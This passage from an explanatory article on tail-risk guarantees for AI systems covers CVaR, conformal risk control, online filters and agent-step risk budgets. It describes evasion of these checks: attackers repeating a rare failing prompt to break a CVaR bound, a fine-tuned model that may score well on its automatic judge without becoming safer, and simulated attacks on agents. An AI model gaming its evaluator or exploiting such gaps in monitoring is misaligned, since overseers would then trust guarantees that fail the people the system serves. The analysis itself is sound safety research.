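Most of this pattern follows from the procedure. At levels 0.9 and 0.95, the best threshold $t$ was 0 or nearly 0. The CVaR test then limits the average trading loss, counting profitable days as 0, to $(1-\beta)c$. Trading half as much halves every loss, so the largest permitted $\lambda$ is proportional to $(1-\beta)c$, and the score is nearly proportional to $\lambda$. Halving the tail from 10% to 5% therefore roughly halves the score, unless the battery is already following the full plan. At level 0.99, the same scaling would give a score of about 0.9 under the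 limit of 2, but a positive threshold, 0.8 on average, raised it to 1.8.

Part of the drop in average score under the CVaR limit was avoidable. When Yeh and colleagues built the limit into the price model's fine-tuning, the average score rose by 7.2% to 22.6% across the nine combinations of limit and level. Fine-tuning for the score alone and applying the limit afterwards brought no such gain.

The certificate also needs a cap on the loss. Yeh and colleagues set it at $100\lambda$ because no loss in their training and validation sets exceeded that amount. The guarantee depends on this cap, which nobody has proved, and a price spike that caused a larger loss would violate the theorem's assumptions.

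### Similar averages, different tails

Developers can also train a language model to improve its worst responses. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of Pythia-70M, a very small model, whose training targeted different amounts of the tail. An existing method samples several responses to each prompt and trains the model on the worst ones, with their share fixed in advance.

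In one task, the model continues prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, and a classifier scores each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. A second task scores the safety of answers to potentially harmful requests, where higher is better.

| Average score | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, worst 80% of responses | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| Toxicity, worst 20% of responses | 0.105 | 0.238 |
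| Safety, worst 80% of responses | 9.14 | 9.16 |
| Safety, worst 20% of responses | 8.48 | 5.47 |

The two versions have nearly the same broad averages, but the version trained on the worst 70% is more than twice as toxic in its worst fifth of responses. Because the best fifth can't be more toxic than the fifth before it, the toxicity figures put the overall mean between 0.069 and 0.082 for the first version and between 0.067 and 0.071 for the second. A user who saw only the mean would have no reason to prefer the version with the milder tail.

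The safety scores are not fully consistent, so they need more caution. The published averages for the worst 40%, 60% and 80% imply an average for each fifth of the responses. For the version trained on the worst 70%, the third fifth averages 12.6 and the fourth only 10.3, although the fourth should be safer by definition. Variation between runs may explain some of this, so the near-tie at 80% is approximate. The 3-point difference in the worst fifth is much larger than the standard deviation of about 0.2.

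All of these numbers are estimates with no certified bound. The scores come from the same kind of automatic model that guided the training, so a version may have learned to score well without becoming safer. The method also computes the tail separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This average detects an occasional bad answer to an ordinary question, but it can understate the harm from a few prompts that always get bad answers. It never exceeds the ordinary CVaR over all responses, because in the dual form it can't shift weight from one prompt to another.

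Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the desired tail share as an input, so an operator can change the share without retraining. At tail shares it had not trained on, this model's results were close to those of models trained separately for each share. In the worst 20% of responses, for example, its toxicity was 0.105, compared with 0.104 for the separately trained model.

### When the tail is expensive to measure

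Some workflows call a language model several times, which makes every test run expensive. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines which steps of such a workflow an evaluator should test most often to estimate its CVaR.

The mean and variance of each step are a poor guide to CVaR. In an example adapted from theirs, one step has a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and 4/9 otherwise, while another has a loss of 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36, but CVaR at 0.9 is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second.

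Their method first runs a small pilot. From the pilot it estimates $\sigma_g$, which measures how much the random outcome of step $g$ moves the final CVaR estimate. If step $g$ gets a share $w_g$ of the $N$ remaining queries, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{w_g},$$

which is smallest when each $w_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$. A step that the workflow rarely reaches can therefore deserve many queries if its outcomes change how bad the worst runs are.

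Bourigault and colleagues tested this on 50 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. A model answers a question, states its confidence, and then reviews its answer up to five times. Each review prompt contains only the question, the current answer and confidence, and an instruction, so an evaluator can test any review step without running the steps before it. The researchers drew responses from recorded distributions whose exact CVaR is known, so they could measure the error of every estimate.

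With six calls per run, the basic method had a larger error than spreading the queries evenly for two of the six models, by a factor of 1.38 for Qwen3-4B and 1.77 for GLM4-32B. The short pilot had missed rare but important outcomes, so the steps that produced them got too few queries. A safer version averages the tail-based shares with shares based on how often the workflow reaches each step. For both models, this reduced the error to less than a tenth of that from even spreading.

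Bourigault and colleagues also examine how often the mean and CVaR depend on different parts of a real workflow. They compare the best allocations for estimating each, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1. On reviews of answers to financial questions, the median distance was 0.000. Severe errors were often rarer than the 10% tail, so CVaR rose and fell with the mean, as it does for pass-or-fail scores. Targeting the mean gave a clearly lower error than targeting the tail in 15 of 16 settings.

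On MMLU-Pro, the distance ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. When the scoring heavily penalised confident mistakes, targeting the tail gave a clearly lower error than targeting the mean in 23 of 24 settings. So even with the same type of workflow, measuring CVaR separately can be worth the effort on one task and add nothing on another.

These results are estimates too. The theory describes the error as the number of queries grows without limit, and Bourigault and colleagues leave guarantees for a fixed number of queries as an open problem.

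### Forecasting failures that nobody has observed

A certificate assigns the worst possible loss to whatever part of the tail the data cannot rule out. A forecast continues the pattern of the largest observed scores. One method scores how close the model comes to failing on each test prompt, plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extends a straight line through them to rarer prompts. The forecast is usually much less pessimistic than a certificate, but it can be too low.

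Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested such forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic. They based each prompt's score on the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest score in the larger set of prompts for all eleven language models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050 others for Qwen3-0.6B, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

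A bend in the tail can raise or lower the forecast, but leaving out a rare kind of prompt that provokes especially bad answers lowers it. If one prompt in 1,000 is of this kind, a test set of 250 will probably contain none, while a set of 2,050 will probably contain at least one.

Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the large set. Because the forecast could also become accurate if the model became riskier, they use only updates that lower a prompt's score. In the Qwen example, the error shrank from 1.8 orders of magnitude to less than 0.3. Across 40 groups of prompts held out from training, the squared error fell by a median factor of 3.3. A type of prompt that is also missing from the training set could still score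 far above the line.

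## What happens with unlucky calibration, changed inputs or repeated use?

A valid certificate can still describe the deployed system poorly. The developer may have drawn an unlucky calibration set, or users may start sending requests unlike those in it. Even if every request meets the certified risk level, the system has many chances to fail over a long task or a busy day.

### One unlucky calibration set

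CRC's bound is an average over calibration sets, but a developer deploys a system calibrated on just one. In the polyp experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the average test loss had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114 across splits. If those averages were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the target of 0.1.

Some of this spread comes from the test images. CRC sets the threshold so that the average loss on the 1,000 calibration images is just under 0.1. The true average differs from that by an error with variance proportional to 1/1,000, and measuring it on 781 test images adds an error with variance proportional to 1/781. Calibration therefore accounts for about 44% of the variance, and the true average loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0075. Most calibration sets would produce a system with a true average between 0.084 and 0.114.

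For pass-or-fail losses, a counting argument gives the share of calibration sets that lead to an error rate above the target. With 500 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, CRC picks the least cautious setting that makes at most 49 errors. A setting whose true error rate is exactly 10% has a 48% chance of making 49 errors or fewer, in which case CRC picks it or something less cautious. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the same 48% figure for the share of calibration sets that lead to an error rate above the target. By the same argument, about 7% of calibration sets lead to an error rate above 12%.

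With more calibration data, the risk exceeds the target by less, but not less often. CRC keeps the average risk across calibration sets almost exactly at the target, so the share of sets that lead to a risk above it approaches one half as $n$ grows.

### Learn then Test

A developer who wants confidence in the one system they deploy needs a high-probability guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, define it as

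$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R(\lambda)$ is the true average loss at setting $\lambda$, and the probability is over calibration sets. Their procedure has three steps.

1. For each candidate setting, state the hypothesis that its true average loss exceeds $\alpha$.
2. Use the calibration losses to compute a p-value for each hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the p-value is at or below any number $u$ with probability at most $u$.
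3. Certify the settings with small enough p-values. With $N$ settings, a p-value of $\delta/N$ or less is always small enough.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified setting meets the target, so the developer can use the same data to choose the most useful one. Unlike ordinary CRC, this method doesn't require losses to fall as caution increases.

Dividing $\delta$ by $N$ is stricter than necessary when the developer knows in advance which settings are likely to be safe. The developer can then test the settings from most to least cautious, using the full $\delta$ for each test, and stop at the first one that fails. This procedure can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

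The extra confidence requires a lower average loss on the calibration cases. With 1,000 cases and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, a setting tested at the full $\delta$ passes if its average loss is about 0.08 or less, compared with 0.0991 for CRC. If the developer divides $\delta$ among 100 settings, the limit falls to about 0.07.

Learn then Test bounds a quantile. The average loss $R(\hat\lambda)$ varies from one calibration set to another, and the guarantee is equivalent to

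$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1-\delta}\big(R(\hat\lambda)\big) \le \alpha.$$

Like any quantile bound, the guarantee doesn't limit the average loss for the remaining share $\delta$ of calibration sets. Suppose a procedure produces a system with an average loss of 0.1 for 90% of calibration sets and 1 for the other 10%. The procedure satisfies the guarantee with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, but its expected loss is 0.19, nearly twice what CRC would allow.

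CRC has the opposite weakness. An expected loss of 0.1 allows up to 20% of calibration sets to produce a system with an average loss of 0.5, by Markov's inequality. A developer can get both guarantees by running CRC with a target of $\alpha\delta$, because Markov's inequality then gives $P(R(\hat\lambda) > \alpha) \le \delta$. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the target is 0.01, which is far stricter than Learn then Test requires.

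In practice, an unlucky calibration set usually leads to a failure rate only modestly above the certified limit. Suppose a developer certifies a severe-failure rate of at most 1% after seeing no severe failures in 299 independent cases. A system with a true rate of 1% passes this test about 5% of the time. At a true rate of 2% the chance is 0.24%, and at 5% it is about two in ten million. The definition allows the rate to be far above the limit for the unlucky share $\delta$ of calibration sets, but a test that counts failures makes this very unlikely, as long as later cases resemble the calibration cases.

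### Recalibrating as data arrive

Many developers will keep adding cases and recalibrating. A guarantee with 95% confidence then applies to each recalibration separately. If a developer recalibrates the threshold every week, an average of up to 2.6 recalibrations a year can miss the target without violating the guarantee.

Hultberg and colleagues prove that if the calibration set keeps growing and the safety margin has the usual size for a single update, the true error rate exceeds the target infinitely often. They derive a larger margin that, with probability $1-\delta$, keeps the error rate within the target at every calibration size. The next table applies their formulas to pass-or-fail losses, with 10,000 calibration cases and $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$.

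| What the guarantee covers | Highest calibration error rate that passes |
|---|---|
| The average over calibration sets | 0.0999 |
| One calibration set of this size, with 90% probability | 0.0932 |
| All calibration sizes at once, with 90% probability | 0.0885 |

A guarantee that covers every future update is less than half a percentage point weaker than one that covers a single update. The proof assumes that all the data, old and new, come independently from the same distribution.

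### When the mix of requests changes

If a developer knows how the requests have changed, they can reweight the calibration losses to match. Each case gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{its share of the new requests}}{\text{its share of the calibration requests}}.$$

If medical questions grow from 2% to 20% of traffic, each medical case in the calibration set gets a weight of 10, and every other case gets about 0.82.

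Reweighting makes the result depend on fewer cases. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a paper about AI agents, tracks this with the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. In the medical example, 10,000 calibration cases have an effective size of about 3,800.

Large weights also raise the minimum number of cases, $n$. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for losses up to $B$ and weights up to $W$. The guarantee requires, among other things, that the most cautious setting have an average loss of at most $\alpha - (WB-\alpha)/n$, minus a further margin. Even if that setting has no loss, $n$ must be at least $WB/\alpha - 1$. Without reweighting, $W = 1$ and this bound is the usual CRC minimum. With $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, a largest weight of 10 raises the minimum from 99 cases to 999.

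*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends Learn then Test in a similar way. In tests on synthetic fraud data and on images, its method was less conservative than one based on rejection sampling, which discards calibration cases until the rest match the new mix.

These methods need accurate weights. Hultberg and colleagues also give a version for changed inputs, but it assumes that the developer knows the weights exactly, and they leave the effect of wrong weights as an open problem. A developer can estimate how much more common medical questions have become, but not how often next month's users will try something new.

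### Attackers and unseen inputs

A CVaR bound requires no weights, but it covers only changes that make no case more than $1/(1-\beta)$ times as common. An attacker who repeats one failing prompt can exceed any such limit if the prompt is rare enough in ordinary use. If ordinary users send the prompt once in ten million requests, an attacker who sends it until it makes up 1% of traffic makes it 100,000 times as common. That exceeds the limit of 100 at $\beta = 0.99$ and the limit of 10,000 at $\beta = 0.9999$.

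Inputs that never occur in the calibration distribution are a bigger problem, because calibration can't show how a system handles them. Two systems could respond identically to every input in that distribution but differ on one new kind of input, where the first is harmless and the second always fails severely. Both would get the same calibration scores and certificate, however many calibration cases the developer collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require the calibration distribution to cover the new inputs before they reweight it.

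An operator can still bound the average loss by limiting how much traffic attackers send. If a share $\varepsilon$ of requests comes from attackers and the rest still follow the calibration distribution, then for losses between 0 and 1,

$$E[L] \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\alpha + \varepsilon.$$

In the running example, attackers who send 1% of requests can raise the mean loss from 0.0105 to about 0.0204. Severe failures could then rise from 20 to about 120 per 10,000 requests, even though the increase in mean loss looks tolerable. The bound is also of little use if the attacker needs only one success.

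### Controlling CVaR against an adaptive opponent

A system can also adjust while it runs, as in the online CVaR method of Chen and colleagues (2026). In each round $k$, the operator chooses a setting $\lambda_k$, and then an opponent who knows $\lambda_k$ chooses how the loss depends on $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ here means less caution, as in a toxicity filter that accepts any response scoring below $\lambda$.

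The method also keeps a trial threshold $t_k$. After observing the loss $L_k$, it computes the same transformed loss that Yeh and colleagues use, $\ell_k = t_k + (L_k - t_k)_+/(1-\beta)$, and makes two updates. The caution update compares the transformed loss with the CVaR target $c$:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - \gamma\,(\ell_k - c),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. The threshold update picks the $t$ that would have worked best on all the losses so far, with a penalty that stops it from jumping around:

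$$t_{k+1} = \arg\min_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big\{\sum_{i \le k}\Big[t + \frac{(L_i - t)_+}{1-\beta}\Big] + \sqrt{q_k}\,\big(t-\tfrac12\big)^2\Big\}.$$

Here $q_k$ is a running total that grows with the number of rounds, and it grows fastest when many losses exceed the trial threshold.

If $\beta = 0.85$, $c = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $t_k = 0.05$, a severe failure has a transformed loss of about 6.38 and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.31. A harmless round has a transformed loss of 0.05 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.0025. It therefore takes about 126 harmless rounds to reverse the drop in $\lambda$ from one severe failure.

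To see why the method controls CVaR, add up the caution updates over $T$ rounds:

$$\sum_{k=1}^T (\ell_k - c) = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

As long as $\lambda$ doesn't fall without limit, the right-hand side stays bounded, and the average transformed loss approaches $c$ or a lower value. The proof assumes that the loss is zero whenever $\lambda$ is negative. A chatbot could satisfy this by refusing every request when $\lambda$ is negative, if refusals count as harmless. A long run of zero losses then also lowers $t_k$, which eventually stops $\lambda$ from falling.

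The last step relates the transformed losses to CVaR. For a fixed $t$, the average transformed loss is never below the CVaR of the losses. Here $t_k$ changes from round to round, so the average could fall below the CVaR, but Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Their Theorem 2.6 bounds the average transformed loss for losses between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^T \ell_k \le c + C_1\frac{\sqrt{T+1}}{T} + \frac{C_2}{T}, \qquad C_1 = \max\Big\{1, \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\Big\}\Big(\frac34 + \frac{1}{4(1-\beta)}\Big).$$

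The middle term is the leading one for large $T$. It falls to 0.1 after about $(C_1/0.1)^2$ rounds:

| Level $\beta$ | $C_1$ | Rounds until the leading term is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 13.7 | 19,000 |
| 0.9 | 29.25 | 86,000 |
| 0.99 | 2,549 | 650 million |

A service with a million requests a day would need almost two years to reach the last figure. These worst-case bounds hold even if the opponent picks every loss to defeat the method, and their constants may be larger than necessary. For the threshold update alone, the proof gives a constant of about 74 at $\beta = 0.99$, while Chen and colleagues show that no method can achieve a constant below about 4.

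### What the online guarantee covers

The theorem bounds the CVaR of the whole sequence of losses that occurred, not the CVaR for each day or the chance that the next request fails. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a day for 100 days, and the CVaR at 0.99 over all one million requests is at most 0.2. This allows 2,000 severe failures, which could all fall on one day.

The caution update makes such a cluster less likely, because each failure makes the system stricter. But it works only if the operator sees each loss before the next request. If people discover the harm a week later, the system will have answered 70,000 more requests. An attacker who wants to disrupt the service can also exploit the quick reaction, since causing one severe failure makes the filter stricter for everyone.

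Chen and colleagues tested the method on responses from Llama 3.2-3B to prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. They filtered and scored the responses as in the earlier toxicity experiment, again using the classifier Detoxify instead of human raters. They used the values of $\beta$, $c$ and $\gamma$ from the worked example above.

The experiment used three streams of responses: one with a stable mix, one that grew steadily more toxic, and one that grew more toxic with sudden jumps. With the online method, the CVaR of the observed losses settled near 0.1 on all three. The method lowered $\lambda$ substantially over time on the two worsening streams. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples for comparison, kept the CVaR well below the target throughout, so the online method's advantage here was that it let more responses through.

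This was a mild test of the theory. Chen and colleagues set the changes in toxicity in advance, so no opponent reacted to the filter. They also discarded the first 100 rounds, when the method was still adjusting.

In a second experiment, the method controlled how much of a portfolio to hold in US stocks from 1991 to 2025, aiming to keep CVaR at 0.01. Measured over rolling 180-day windows, CVaR stayed near the target on average but rose during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence after 2020.

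### Many steps in one task

An agent that completes a task in many steps can fail at each of them. If every step has an independent 0.1% chance of a severe failure, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%.$$

The earlier example, in which the combined loss of two components broke their quantile certificates, works the same way with 100 parts instead of two. Retries also increase the chance of a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that a query which nearly always gets a safe answer can still have a small chance of a harmful one. If query $x_i$ has probability $p_i$ of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in $n$ independent responses is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$. At 0.1% per attempt, a user who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

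Without independence, a per-step guarantee says much less about the task. Suppose 10,000 tasks of 100 steps each contain 1,000 severe failures in total, so the rate per step is always 0.1%:

| How the failures fall | Tasks with a severe failure | CVaR at 0.99, per step | CVaR at 0.99, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of 10 tasks | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Independently across all steps | about 9.5% | 0.1 | 1 |
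| One each in 1,000 tasks | 10% | 0.1 | 1 |

In the per-task column, a task has a loss of 1 if any of its steps fails severely. The same per-step certificate applies to these cases, although the share of tasks that fail differs by a factor of 100. A developer who certifies steps needs a severe failure rate of at most 0.01% per step to guarantee that at most 1% of tasks fail, however the failures are spread across tasks.

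Failures in real agents are often dependent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked language models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, looking up one number per turn. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If accuracy were a constant 99% per turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by then.

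To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong ones. Inserting wrong answers did not have this effect on models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. The models date from 2025, and newer ones can handle far longer tasks, but late steps still aren't exchangeable with early steps, so a calibration set of short tasks may provide little evidence about long ones.

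### Certifying whole runs

A developer can avoid assumptions about how steps depend on one another by treating the complete run as one case. Opoku and Banahene apply CRC in this way to agents that retrieve documents and call tools. They give each step a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1 and combine the scores into

$$S = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j).$$

This is at least the highest step score and at most the sum of all the step scores. The agent accepts a run if $S \le \lambda$. Otherwise it tries again or hands the case to a person. Auditors label failures in the calibration runs, and CRC picks the highest $\lambda$ that meets the target. The steps within a run may depend on one another in any way, but the calibration runs must be exchangeable with the next run.

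Scoring the whole run also catches failures that don't show up in the final answer. Suppose 2% of runs are accepted with a wrong final answer, and another 5% are accepted with a plausible answer based on a document that doesn't support it. A certificate based on final answers covers only the 2%, although 7% of runs are accepted with some failure.

Because a rejected run counts as having no loss, the guarantee limits the share of all runs that are accepted and then fail, but not the failure rate among accepted runs. If the agent accepts only 10% of runs and half of those fail, the loss is 0.05, which satisfies a target of 0.05 even though a user who sees only accepted runs would see a 50% failure rate.

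Certifying whole runs also takes more work for each case. Showing that the task failure rate is at most 1% requires at least 99 complete runs without an accepted failure. With 100 steps per run, that means auditing 9,900 steps.

### A shared budget for tail risk

*ToolChain-CRC* treats all runs that contain a complete failure as equally bad. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, instead add up graded costs over the run and try to prevent the outcomes with the highest total cost. Each step's cost is based on fixed rules and a language model's judgement, and the whole run has a budget of 20. The method makes the following check before each step:

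1. Sample 200 possible outcomes of the proposed step and score the cost of each.
2. Average the highest 5% of the costs, giving more weight to the worst. This is a spectral risk measure.
3. Compare the result with what remains of the budget after earlier steps.
4. If it fits, take the step. If it would exactly use up the budget, take the step and then stop. If it is too high, go back and try a different action, and return a safe default response if repeated attempts fail.

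A costly early step leaves less room for risk later, which separate limits for each step would not achieve.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated attacks against agents built on four language models. For one type of attack, the average success rate was 76.9% without a defence, 63.9% with the best alternative and 45.2% with the method. For another type, the rates were 48.6%, 46.0% and 29.7%. With the method, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it, but used 2.3 times as much computation.

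When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with a plain average, the success rate for the first type of attack rose to 78.9%, slightly higher than with no defence. This suggests the tail measure matters a great deal, though a smaller budget might have recovered some of the difference. An average is never higher than a measure that gives more weight to the worst cases, so it lets more steps through with the same budget.

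The method has no formal guarantee, because its tail measure is an estimate from 200 samples. If a step has a 0.1% chance of a severe outcome, there is an 82% chance that none of those samples will contain one. The step would then pass the check, and the 9.5% chance of a severe failure over 100 such steps could barely fall.

### Failures that strike on one day

The choice of unit matters in the same way when failures cluster in time. Suppose the service with 10,000 requests a day has 2,000 severe failures in 100 days and no milder errors. The failures could be spread evenly or all fall on one day. The daily loss in the next table is the share of that day's requests that fail severely.

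| | 20 failures every day | 2,000 failures on one day |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per request | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| CVaR at 0.99, per request | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean daily loss | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| VaR at 0.99, daily loss | 0.002 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.99, daily loss | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Every per-request measure is the same in both columns. A developer who pools the requests from all 100 days and shuffles them before calibration can't tell the two services apart. But a hospital that can catch and correct 20 dangerous answers a day may not be able to cope with 2,000. The second service looks riskier only by the CVaR of the daily loss. It looks safer by the daily VaR, because 99 of its 100 days have no failures.

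Software faults can cause this kind of clustering. InfoQ (2025) reported that three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's responses. One of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour on 31 August 2025. Most of the affected responses were probably far from severe failures, but a fault in a safety filter could spread just as quickly.

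An operator who worries about bad days can certify the daily loss directly, but each day then counts as only one calibration case, however many requests it contains. To certify with CRC that at most 1% of days are bad, the operator needs at least 99 days without a bad one. For 95% confidence about one fixed system, the operator needs 299 independent days, about ten months. Few AI services run unchanged for that long, and each new model or software update raises doubt about whether the earlier days are still exchangeable with the next one.
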